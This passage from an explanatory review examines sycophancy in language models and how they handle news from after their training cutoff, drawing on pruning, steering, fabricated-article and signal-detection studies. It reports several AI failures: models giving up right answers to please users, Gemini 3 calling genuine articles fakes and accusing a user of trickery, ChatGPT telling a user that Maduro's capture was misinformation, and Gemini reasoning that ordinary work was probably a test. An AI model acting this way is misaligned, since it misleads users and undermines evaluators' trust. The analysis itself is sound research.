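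Comparing different models also can't show that resistance to users causes resistance to corrections, because one model might be more confident in its answers and so harder for anyone to persuade. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also compared each model with itself. They added system prompts that told the models not to be too agreeable and, for two small open-weight models, changed the activations directly. The measures that most reduced agreement with the user also tended to most reduce agreement with credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

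Those correlations don't show how many good corrections the models stopped accepting. If every measure reduced agreement with credible sources by exactly a tenth as much as it reduced agreement with users, the correlation would be 1, but the models would still accept most of the good corrections they accepted before.

Another difficulty is that the user reported what the expert or textbook said, except when the model called a tool. A model instructed by one of the system prompts to treat "the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate" could reasonably doubt that the professor had said it. Some of the drop in agreement with experts may therefore come from distrust of the user who quoted them. A fairer test would put the expert's statement in a document that the system had retrieved itself.

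### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

Prompts leave a model's weights unchanged, so they can't show whether sycophancy and updating depend on the same parts of the model. To test this, Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checked whether the models still accepted corrections. They chose the weights separately for each model:

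1. They collected 512 examples in which the model had given up a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. None of these examples mentioned an expert, reference work or tool.
2. They collected another 512 examples of behaviour they wanted to keep, half of them ordinary factual questions and half general instructions.
3. They gave each weight a *pruning score*, which estimates how much removing it would discourage the sycophantic replies.
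4. They gave each weight a *preservation score*, which estimates how much removing it would disturb the replies they wanted to keep.
5. They protected the weights with the highest preservation scores, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for pruning.

The scores for a weight w use the *loss*, ℓ, a number that is low when the model finds a reply likely. The *gradient*, ∂ℓ/∂w, measures how the loss changes as w changes:

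> pruning score = average of (−w × ∂ℓ/∂w) over the sycophantic examples
>
> preservation score = average of |w × ∂ℓ/∂w| over the examples to keep

For example, if w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the reply about 10% less likely. The preservation score ignores the sign because a large change in either direction could damage behaviour worth keeping. Both scores approximate the effect of removing a single weight, so the researchers measured the actual effect of removing all 1,000 together, about one in ten million of the weights they could have removed.

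On new questions with familiar wording, yielding fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. It also fell when users applied pressure in new ways, and on a dataset the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. As a control, removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of each model had almost no effect on yielding.

The models weren't broadly damaged either, since none of their scores on 12 general tests fell by more than 4 percentage points. Two of those tests replaced ordinary labels with meaningless words such as "foo", which the models had to interpret from examples in the prompt. Scores on these two tests changed little or improved, so the models could still learn from context.

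But the models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources were right. The next table shows how far a suggestion moved each model towards the suggested answer, measured as the change in the natural log of the odds.

| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Llama reduction | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 35% | 16.4 | 9.4 | 42% |
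| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 40% | 25.0 | 15.9 | 36% |
| **Reliable source suggests the right answer** | **6.1** | **2.9** | **53%** | **24.9** | **18.7** | **25%** |

If Llama initially gave the right answer a probability of 5%, a reliable source's suggestion would raise that to about 96% before the weights are removed, but only to about 48% afterwards. Llama lost a larger share of its response to good corrections than of its response to users' mistakes. Qwen did the reverse, so reducing sycophancy doesn't weaken the response to good corrections to the same extent in every model.

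Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions in the prompts. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before (30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama), whereas two random sets would share almost none. When the researchers selected weights for simple factual recall, only about 1% matched the sycophancy set.

Even so, most of the weights differed. Some of that difference is noise, because repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered only 70% of the same weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The overlap between sycophancy and updating was a little under half of those figures, which are what one would expect if the two behaviours used identical weights. The behaviours share part of their mechanism, as Ma and colleagues' comparison of neurons had also suggested, but probably not all of it.

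It's also possible that some of the shared weights just make a model choose an option that the prompt has mentioned favourably, without weighing evidence, because both sets of examples name one of the available answers or cast doubt on it. The factual-recall comparison can't rule this out because its questions contained no suggested answers. One check would be to select weights using prompts that only instruct the model to choose a particular option.

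### Steering against sycophancy

Like Ma and colleagues, Buchan (2026) tried *steering* a model by adding a signal to its activations. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, he took Llama-3-8B's average activations when it disagreed, subtracted its average activations when it agreed, and used the difference to steer it away from agreement. He tested opposite claims on each topic, because a model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just going along with the user.

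On topics where the model had endorsed both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%. In these tests, Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt and a steering signal half as strong, agreement with the facts fell from 100% to 70%. A test that included only false claims would have missed this damage. However, the study covers one small model, and the method had little effect on another, Mistral-7B.

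Lee found a similar drop in corrections. Steering reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers when challenged, from 6.1% to zero. But it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected its wrong answers, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so overall accuracy didn't improve.

Lee tested this steering only with the model answering immediately, and another of his experiments suggests that this matters. He trained a classifier to predict from models' internal states which wrong answers they would correct. The classifier also helped predict which right answers they would abandon when replies were cut short, but not when the models had room to finish reasoning. Shapira and colleagues also asked models for only an option letter, so their results may overstate how closely the two behaviours are linked in models that reason at length.

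Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that agreement can be separated more cleanly. They compared *sycophantic agreement*, such as agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5, with *genuine agreement*, such as agreeing that it is 6. In Qwen3-30B, the two produced almost the same pattern of activations in the early layers but clearly different patterns by the middle layers. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised it by an average of 17 percentage points, while the other behaviours measured changed by only about 1 point.

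This shows that a model can distinguish the two kinds of agreement internally, but most of the tests *increased* sycophancy, which started near zero, so they don't show that developers could suppress it as cleanly. The main experiments also used only questions that the model could already answer, so genuine agreement meant agreeing with something it already knew rather than accepting a correction. If a user names Osei as the current officeholder, a model whose training data ends before he takes office might represent agreement as sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy could then make the model reject the news while still agreeing with facts it already knows.

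### Flattery may have a different cause

Sycophancy can also mean praising poor work or endorsing a user's questionable behaviour. Removing the 1,000 weights didn't consistently reduce these habits. For example, Llama's rate of overly positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems stayed at about 50%, while Qwen's rose from 42% to 48%. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that models represent praise separately from both kinds of agreement, and that steering can change praise with much less effect on agreement.

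The approval account may still explain flattery better than it explains factual mistakes, since a model can praise someone without changing its position. Like human raters, automated graders might encourage flattery. In one experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when trained with instructions that played those values down.

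Models may also agree for different reasons without showing it in their replies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but the three cases were perfectly separable in the model's activations from layer 14 onwards. Some of that difference may reflect the different prompts. When the researchers removed the personality instructions, leaving only the situation, a classifier could still identify the three cases from the activations with 97% accuracy, although the situations also differed. The experiment shows that a model can represent such motives when a prompt suggests them, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, leads a model to agree with an ordinary user's factual mistake.

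## Facts newer than the model's training data

Most experiments on yielding and correction use facts that a model could have learned in training. News from after the training cutoff is harder to judge, because a report that Daniel Osei was elected mayor of Eastmere would contradict what the model learned whether the report was true or invented.

### Why true and invented news look alike

A model without a search tool can still consider how likely an event was, who reported it and how the report is written. But real news is often surprising. On the morning of 3 January 2026, Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the United States had struck Venezuela and said it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. This would have seemed about as unlikely as many hoaxes to a model whose training data ended a year earlier.

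Fakes also appeared alongside the true reports. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes fake pictures of a real event. A model could correctly identify such a picture as fake and then wrongly conclude that Maduro was still free. People fake pictures of real events as well as imaginary ones, so a fake picture is weak evidence about whether the event took place.

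Searching helps because a real event of this size soon produces many independent reports, while an invented one usually doesn't. Without a search tool, a model has only the text it was given.

### Can models spot an invented article?

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested how well models judge news from after their training cutoffs. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic figures. For each question, a language model that wasn't being tested wrote a realistic news report of an event that never happened.

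The researchers showed four models one passage at a time, gave them the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a "fabricated" verdict.

| Model | Called invented articles fabricated | Called genuine passages fabricated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 4.6 |
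| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 1.5 |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 2.1 |

The models caught most of the invented articles (first column), but they also rejected much of the real news. If 1% of articles are invented, a "fabricated" verdict raises the probability that an article is invented to only about 2% on average. GLM missed a few invented articles, but its verdicts were the most informative because it rejected the fewest genuine ones.

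The models were much better at detecting fabrications when they compared passages than when they judged one alone. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. They may have responded to something in the writing, since a language model wrote all the invented articles.

Zhang and Stadie then had a model make each forecast twice, first from genuine passages and then with the invented article at the top of its context. Of the forecasts that initially contradicted the article, 82% of those about shares and 74% of those about prediction markets switched to the side it supported. Repeating share forecasts without the article reversed 17% of them.

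The models called nearly every invented article fabricated when asked, yet usually followed it when forecasting. When they retrieved passages once before forecasting, they cited the invented event in their written reasoning as the reason for 95% of the forecasts and questioned it in only 6%. Zhang and Stadie point out that the forecasting task is to weigh evidence, not to check it.

Following the article may be rational. If invented articles are rare, a relevant news report should usually change a forecast, and a verdict also given to 46% of genuine passages is a poor reason to ignore it. An invented article changed the decision on shares in 64% of cases, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position. But only the invented article was written to answer the question, so this difference doesn't show that invented news is more convincing to models.

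On the share questions, the invented article lowered forecast accuracy from 50% to 15% when it pointed to the wrong answer, and raised it from 46% to 86% when it happened to point to the right one. Average accuracy was 52% with the article and 48% without it, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that the model coped well with false news.

### What a filter costs

A developer could have the model first check each passage and discard any it classifies as fabricated. In one set of share questions, this filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and reduced reversed forecasts from 74% to 23%. Forecasts change at close to that lower rate even with no invented article present.

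But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers added as a comparison. Zhang and Stadie combined the filter with a second defence, which divides the news archive among eight runs of the model and takes the middle forecast. The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages.

Losing this news had little measurable effect on average accuracy, but it made the forecasts less useful. Of the forecasts that were confident without the filter, only 37% stayed confident and predicted the same outcome with it on. For the rest, the model usually has less information than a reader of the same newspapers. In the Eastmere example, a filter like this might protect users from a forged election report, but it would also discard the real one nearly half the time.

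### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can reject clear evidence about the present. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* includes an account by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, of trying Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model refused to believe that the year was 2025 and said he was trying to trick it. When he gave it articles and images, it called them fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" that they were AI-generated.

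Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. It wrote that its "internal clock was wrong", according to *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch report.

Some of this doubt was reasonable, since users can upload forged articles and the model had no way to check them. But a model should expect the current date to be later than its training data, because people start using it after training ends and go on using it for months or years. It should therefore treat a user's claim that a year has passed as highly plausible.

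The model assumed the articles had to be fake, found "giveaways" in genuine material, and treated them as further evidence, which made the mistake worse. This is the error, described earlier, of counting one's starting belief twice.

Karpathy thought he had an early version with a stale system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which might excuse the mistake. If those instructions implied an earlier date, the model was choosing between the developer's word and a user's. The story also doesn't show why searching worked. The model may give more weight to its own tool than to a user's uploads, as the experiments by Shapira and colleagues would suggest, or the search may have supplied more evidence.

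### Stale memory or a failure to search?

Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the day of Maduro's capture, WIRED reporters asked the free versions of four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. WIRED published the answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

| Service | Model's knowledge cutoff | Answer |
|---|---|---|
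| ChatGPT (5.1) | September 2024 | Denied that it had happened |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | January 2025 for reliable knowledge, though its training data runs to July 2025 | Had no record of it, then searched and confirmed it |
| Gemini (Gemini 3) | January 2025 | Confirmed it, citing 15 sources |
| Perplexity | Unknown model | Denied that it had happened |

ChatGPT wrote that Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, a search service, suggested that any claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

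WIRED called the denials expected behaviour because the models' training data was old. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism argued in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that old data doesn't fully explain them. ChatGPT had given an outdated answer two days earlier, but when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search.

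WIRED's own results support this. Claude and Gemini also had knowledge cutoffs about a year before the event, and both found the news, so it was available at the time. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that ChatGPT was answering correctly a couple of hours later, and he supposes that OpenAI had already patched the problem. Inconsistent searching would explain the change equally well, but even a patch made that quickly would leave the model's stored knowledge mostly unchanged.

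Searching takes time and computing power, so AI companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need it. These systems can misjudge a question much as a model can misjudge a document. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. If the system did this because the question sounded improbable, the service puts less effort into checking true events when they are more surprising.

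Failing to search doesn't explain why ChatGPT's answer was so confident. A model with old data and no search results can answer that it has no record of an event, as Claude did at first, but ChatGPT told a well-informed user that the event hadn't happened. CJR warns that answers like this could persuade people that they have been misled when they haven't. Such denials would be rarer if the model decided better when to search, but it would still need to distinguish "I have no record of this" from "this is false" whenever a search is unavailable or fails.

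Neither case shows that training models to doubt what users say was to blame, because nobody compared Gemini 3 or ChatGPT with a version that hadn't had such training. Old training data, a search tool that was off or unused, and possibly an outdated system prompt could account for most of what happened.

### Models that take the present for fiction

A model can also accept a recent date in its answers while treating it as fictional in its reasoning. Alice Blair described this in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025). She asked Gemini 3 to help edit an issue of her newsletter about AI and read Google's summary of its reasoning. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model reasoned that this date was in the future and that the newsletter must therefore be fiction. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary. In another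 chat, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

The edits Blair received showed no sign that the model had mistaken the news report for fiction, so testing only the final answer would not have revealed the error. But the error could still affect the work. In its reasoning, the model planned to edit for flow, clarity and internal consistency, and an editor who believes a news report is fiction has no reason to check whether it is true.

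Other users had similar experiences. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes one who says that Gemini often doubted the date during programming work, and sometimes doubted its own search results. The post also says that the estimates Gemini gave Blair for the chance that an ordinary coding task was a test ranged from 10% to 65%. These anecdotes about one model don't show how common the problem was, or whether other developers' models share it.

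More evidence may not correct a model that suspects it is being tested. Someone designing a test that simulates a future date would include realistic articles with consistent dates, so the model would expect to see the same articles whether the situation was real or not. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and even a hundred articles would not change the suspicion. A forged article about Mayor Osei is different, because independent reports can expose it. A low starting probability should keep the suspicion of a test low, since people mostly use a released model for real work.

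Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on test-like tasks that it learned to expect them everywhere. Some users suspect that training against prompt injection contributes. Attackers often plant instructions together with a false story about the model's situation, so a model trained to resist them might become suspicious of any text that makes its situation seem strange, such as a date later than it expects. If these users are right, doubt training has made a model reject the truth, but this is still only a conjecture. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model that differ only in their training against planted instructions, then comparing how they respond to recent news.

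### What year does a model think it is?

A model that allows for the passage of time needs to know how much has passed:

> time elapsed = current date − training cutoff

As the earlier calculations showed, a model that ignores the time since its training cutoff can reject a true report even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. But models can be wrong about both their cutoff date and the current date.

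Models are often wrong about their own training cutoffs. According to *LLMLagBench*, which tests models on news from 2021 to 2025, Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its answers reflected events up to late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was off by about two years. Some models also have no single cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. It had therefore learned some of the news from nearly the last two years of its training data but missed a good deal.

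The current date is more complicated still, because a model can have more than one idea of it. This is the finding of van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They measured the year in two ways:

- The *declarative year* is the year a model states when asked what year it is.
- The *associative year* is the year its grammar implies. The researchers had models continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether they preferred a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The associative year is the first for which the present and future forms together are more likely.

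Models learn the associative year from ordinary text during pre-training. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, it was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Models learn the declarative year later, when developers train them to follow instructions. Before that stage, the small model OLMo2-1B gave years that varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards, it always gave 2023. When the researchers shifted all the years in its instruction data forward or back, its answer shifted with them.

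Without the date in its prompt, a model will usually give a year close to the end of its training data, whatever the real year is. One remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, which Van Adrichem and colleagues tried with every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with such prompts gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

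The 1.7% probably understates how well the remedy works. It amounts to about six of the 351 years, and because the associative year never moved outside 2019 to 2030, all six matches must fall within those twelve years. The tenses therefore matched about half the time in that range. Most of the failures came from asking the model to imagine a year decades or centuries away, whereas in practice a model usually needs to move forward by only a year or two.

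When told the year, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 both stated it correctly every time, but their verb tenses matched it in 1% of cases for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. Editing the weights could change either the year a model stated or the year its tenses implied, but changing one barely affected the other.

These results may help explain how Gemini 3 could be given the date in its system prompt and still reason as if that date were in the future. But that is a guess, because van Adrichem and colleagues studied open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether a model with an outdated associative year is more likely to reject recent news.

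### When the weights hold both the old fact and the new one

Suppose Osei had taken office in January, two months before the model's training data ended. The data would then include a few articles about Mayor Osei and years of articles about Mayor Lindqvist. The model might have learned both names but still answer "Lindqvist". *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls this *parametric temporal conflict*. It occurs when two conditions hold:

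> without a date: P(old answer) > P(new answer)
>
> with a date: P(new answer) is much greater than P(old answer)

The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, covering political leaders, company heads and sports coaches. They asked four open-weight models who held each post, with and without a date from the new holder's time in office. To exclude cases where a model had never learned the newer name, they kept only records in which the model gave that name a reasonable probability when the prompt included the date. This left between 28% and 66% of the records, depending on the model.

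Among those records, 4% to 10% met both conditions. In these cases, starting the question with a date produced the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. These rates are less impressive because a case counted as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the newer name when asked a dated question. Still, they show that a model can give a stale answer when its weights contain a better one.

Most stale answers in the experiment could not be fixed this way. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the outdated name in more than half of the records, but only about 7% of all records were confirmed conflicts. In most of the other stale cases, the model either hadn't learned the newer name well enough or didn't prefer it even when given a date. Confirmed conflicts were most common for heads of state, where a stale answer is likely to matter most.

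The researchers also copied a model's activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one. This switched the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflicts, so the preference for the old name depends on an identifiable part of the model's processing. But their detector for questions that involve a conflict did little better than chance. Developers can't easily pick out the questions that need a date, though they can put the date in every prompt.

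Putting a date in a question can't make a model recall a fact that its weights don't contain. If Osei won the election after the training data ended, asking who is mayor "as of October 2026" can at best make the model less confident that Lindqvist still is. The model can get Osei's name only from a document, and it then has to judge whether the document is reliable.

### What developers tell models about later events

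Recent models can be good at admitting that they don't know. Before their experiment, Zhang and Stadie asked each of their five models about roughly 20 events from 2026 without giving it any documents, and every model answered "unknown" every time. Older models were less consistent. In *LLMLagBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after its cutoff, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and often guessed.

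Open questions like these don't test whether a model will deny a recent event, though. A model can truthfully say it doesn't know who won an election and still contradict a user who says Osei won. WIRED, by contrast, stated that Maduro had been captured and asked why.

Anthropic has tried to deal with this in several ways through its published system prompts for Claude. The prompts include the current date, as Willison noted of those for Claude 4. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 also needed a line naming the US president, partly because the model's data was old. Willison explains that the model had also learned that Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, which made it reject a similar claim that was true. Anthropic dropped the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7, which Willison attributes to that model's newer cutoff of January 2026.

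According to elvec1o's independent comparison, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, the Opus 4.7 prompt also has a "search_first" section near the top that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt didn't have. The section's name suggests that Anthropic wanted the model to search before answering from memory, the step ChatGPT missed in the Maduro case.

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Willison (2026) quotes a notice about these events that Anthropic added for Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic explains that the events happened after the model's training data ended and that the notice is the model's only source of information about them. Anthropic asks Claude to confirm the events, not deny them, if a user brings them up, and to check for newer information if it can search, because things may have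 changed since.

A notice like this is a good way to present a new fact, because the model learns where the information came from, why it has no memory of the event and how the information might go out of date. It fits Anthropic's instruction to Claude Fable 5.1 to neither confirm nor deny events after its training that it can't check, because the notice gives the model a source it can rely on instead of only the user's word.

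But a developer can write such notices for only a few events, and Anthropic won't add one about the mayor of Eastmere. Willison suggests reading system prompts as lists of things that models used to do wrong, and the lines about the president and the suspension fit that description. For most news, a model needs general habits, such as expecting officeholders to change, or a briefing on recent events to help it judge new claims.

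The published prompts also leave out the instructions that matter most for news. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. In his notes on Fable 5.1, Willison reports that Claude's full instructions include separate blocks for web search and citations that aren't in the published prompt. Outsiders can therefore read what Anthropic tells Claude to do when it can't check a report of Osei's election, but not how it tells Claude to weigh search results.

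## Teaching discernment instead of general doubt

A model that rejects more false claims after training may have learned to recognise them, or only to reject more claims of every kind. Psychologists who train people to spot misinformation face the same question and answer it with *signal detection theory*. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static.

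### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every claim gives the reader an impression of how true it seems. True claims seem truer on average, but the impressions overlap, so a dull hoax can seem more plausible than a strange fact. What the reader believes then depends on two separate quantities:

- *Sensitivity* is the average distance between the impressions that true and false claims give. It measures discernment.
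- The *criterion* is how true a claim has to seem before the reader accepts it. A reader with a strict criterion readily says "false".

The *hit rate* is the share of true claims that the reader accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of false claims that the reader accepts. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

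where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Here are four imaginary readers:

| Reader | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 1 |
| Moderate | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 |
| Sceptical | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 1 |
| Discerning | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 2 |

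Suppose a course on misinformation turns trusting readers into sceptical ones. They now believe 16% of false claims instead of 50%, so they would score as well as the discerning reader on a test with only false claims. But they also believe only half of the true claims, and they are no better at telling the two apart. If 95 of every 100 stories they read are true, the course leads them to reject fewer than two additional false stories and 32 additional true ones.

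Subtracting one rate from the other is better than looking at false claims alone, but the difference still depends partly on the reader's criterion. The moderate reader's difference is 4 points larger than the trusting reader's, although both have the same sensitivity. A change in criterion alone can also move the selectivity score for models, updating minus yielding, by a few points.

A strict criterion isn't always a mistake. The best one depends on how common false claims are and how much harm each error does:

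> accept a claim if its likelihood ratio > (share of claims that are false ÷ share that are true) × (cost of believing a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth)

If both errors are equally bad, the sceptical reader's criterion is ideal when about 62% of claims are false. It would suit someone sorting through a hoaxer's website, but it is too sceptical for someone reading the local paper in Eastmere. Training on documents that are half false can make a model too sceptical in the same way.

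### Games, warnings and media literacy

Most people can already tell true news from false fairly well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They made somewhat bigger errors on true news than on false, so they leaned towards doubt. They were more sceptical of headlines that went against their politics, but their discernment did not change significantly. In the theory's terms, they applied a stricter criterion to unwelcome news, as a model might to any text that contradicts its memory.

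Telling people to be wary can therefore do harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Advice about health news made American adults more suspicious of accurate reports about cancer, according to *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*.

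Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in false claims but also in true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were mostly too small to be significant. Versions meant to work better, such as one that taught people to spot bias instead of fake news, did no better. In the United States, where the researchers checked again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

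Much of the dispute about discernment concerns a free online game called *Bad News*. Players take the role of a fake-news publisher and gain followers with six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Its designers compare the game to a vaccine because exposure to weak manipulation is supposed to protect players against stronger manipulation later. Psychologists call this approach *inoculation*.

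Early studies found that players gave false headlines lower ratings after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, using a measure of sensitivity called the *area under the curve*. This is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. In one experiment the players' score rose from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while their tendency to call everything false clearly increased.

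The largest study, with 13,564 players, did show a gain in discernment, from 0.88 to 0.91. But its designers had invented the false headlines and taken the true ones from major news events. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that many players would already have known that the true headlines were true, so growing suspicion could affect only their judgments of the false ones.

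In another apparent success, 1,002 people in India showed better discernment after the game. But they rated different headlines before and after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, swapped the order of the sets for half of them, and found no significant change in sensitivity or criterion.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of students repeat one of the early experiments with more true posts. Across 353 participants, the game lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51. The teams found no improvement in discernment.

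Supporters of inoculation have since published a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data came from the supporters' own research group. If their false examples share a giveaway that real misinformation lacks, all 33 experiments could have the same flaw.

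*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but didn't improve their discernment. Paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without changing how strict they were. If the payment result holds up, people have some ability that they don't normally use. Models may be similar, since those tested by Zhang and Stadie could usually recognise an invented article when asked to but relied on it when making a forecast.

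The two analyses can't both be right about inoculation in general. The independent experiments mostly show no gain, so it would be unwise to assume that teaching people about manipulation makes them more discerning. Many studies can't help resolve this because they didn't measure discernment. Of the 42 studies covered by *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 reported how credible misinformation seemed to people, but only 12 reported how well people distinguished it from real information.

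### Teaching the tactics of persuasion

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried a similar approach on models and people. They began with 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, most of them false or misleading. With a language model, they sorted the persuasion tactics in these claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They then used the results to write a briefing on how common each tactic is and which ones tend to occur together.

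A list of tactics isn't enough to identify a falsehood. Appeals to authority occurred in about 65% of the claims, but honest reporters also quote officials and experts. A reader would also need to know how often such appeals occur in true claims to judge how much they should lower belief, and the collection can't show that. Guo and colleagues therefore added a short reminder that persuasive language doesn't by itself make a claim false.

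The researchers tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, using 40 true claims about events after its training cutoff and 240 false claims about the same events, written by another model. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. The researchers measured discernment as its average rating of true claims minus its average rating of false ones. They then repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

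| Briefing | Gap for GPT-4o-mini, all claims | Gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, claims it reported no factual basis for judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Request to consider accuracy | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Tactics only | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Tactics and reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

With the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini rated false claims lower (2.63 instead of 3.25) and true claims higher (4.69 instead of 4.03), so it hadn't just become more suspicious. Teaching a model what manipulation looks like without the reminder can make its judgement worse. When Gemini learned only the tactics, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims didn't fall.

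The reminder affected GPT-4o-mini differently, widening the gap from 1.61 to 2.06 without improving how well the model ranked true claims above false ones. The area under the curve, which measures that ranking, rose from 0.68 with no briefing to about 0.82 when the model learned the tactics, and was 0.81 with the reminder added.

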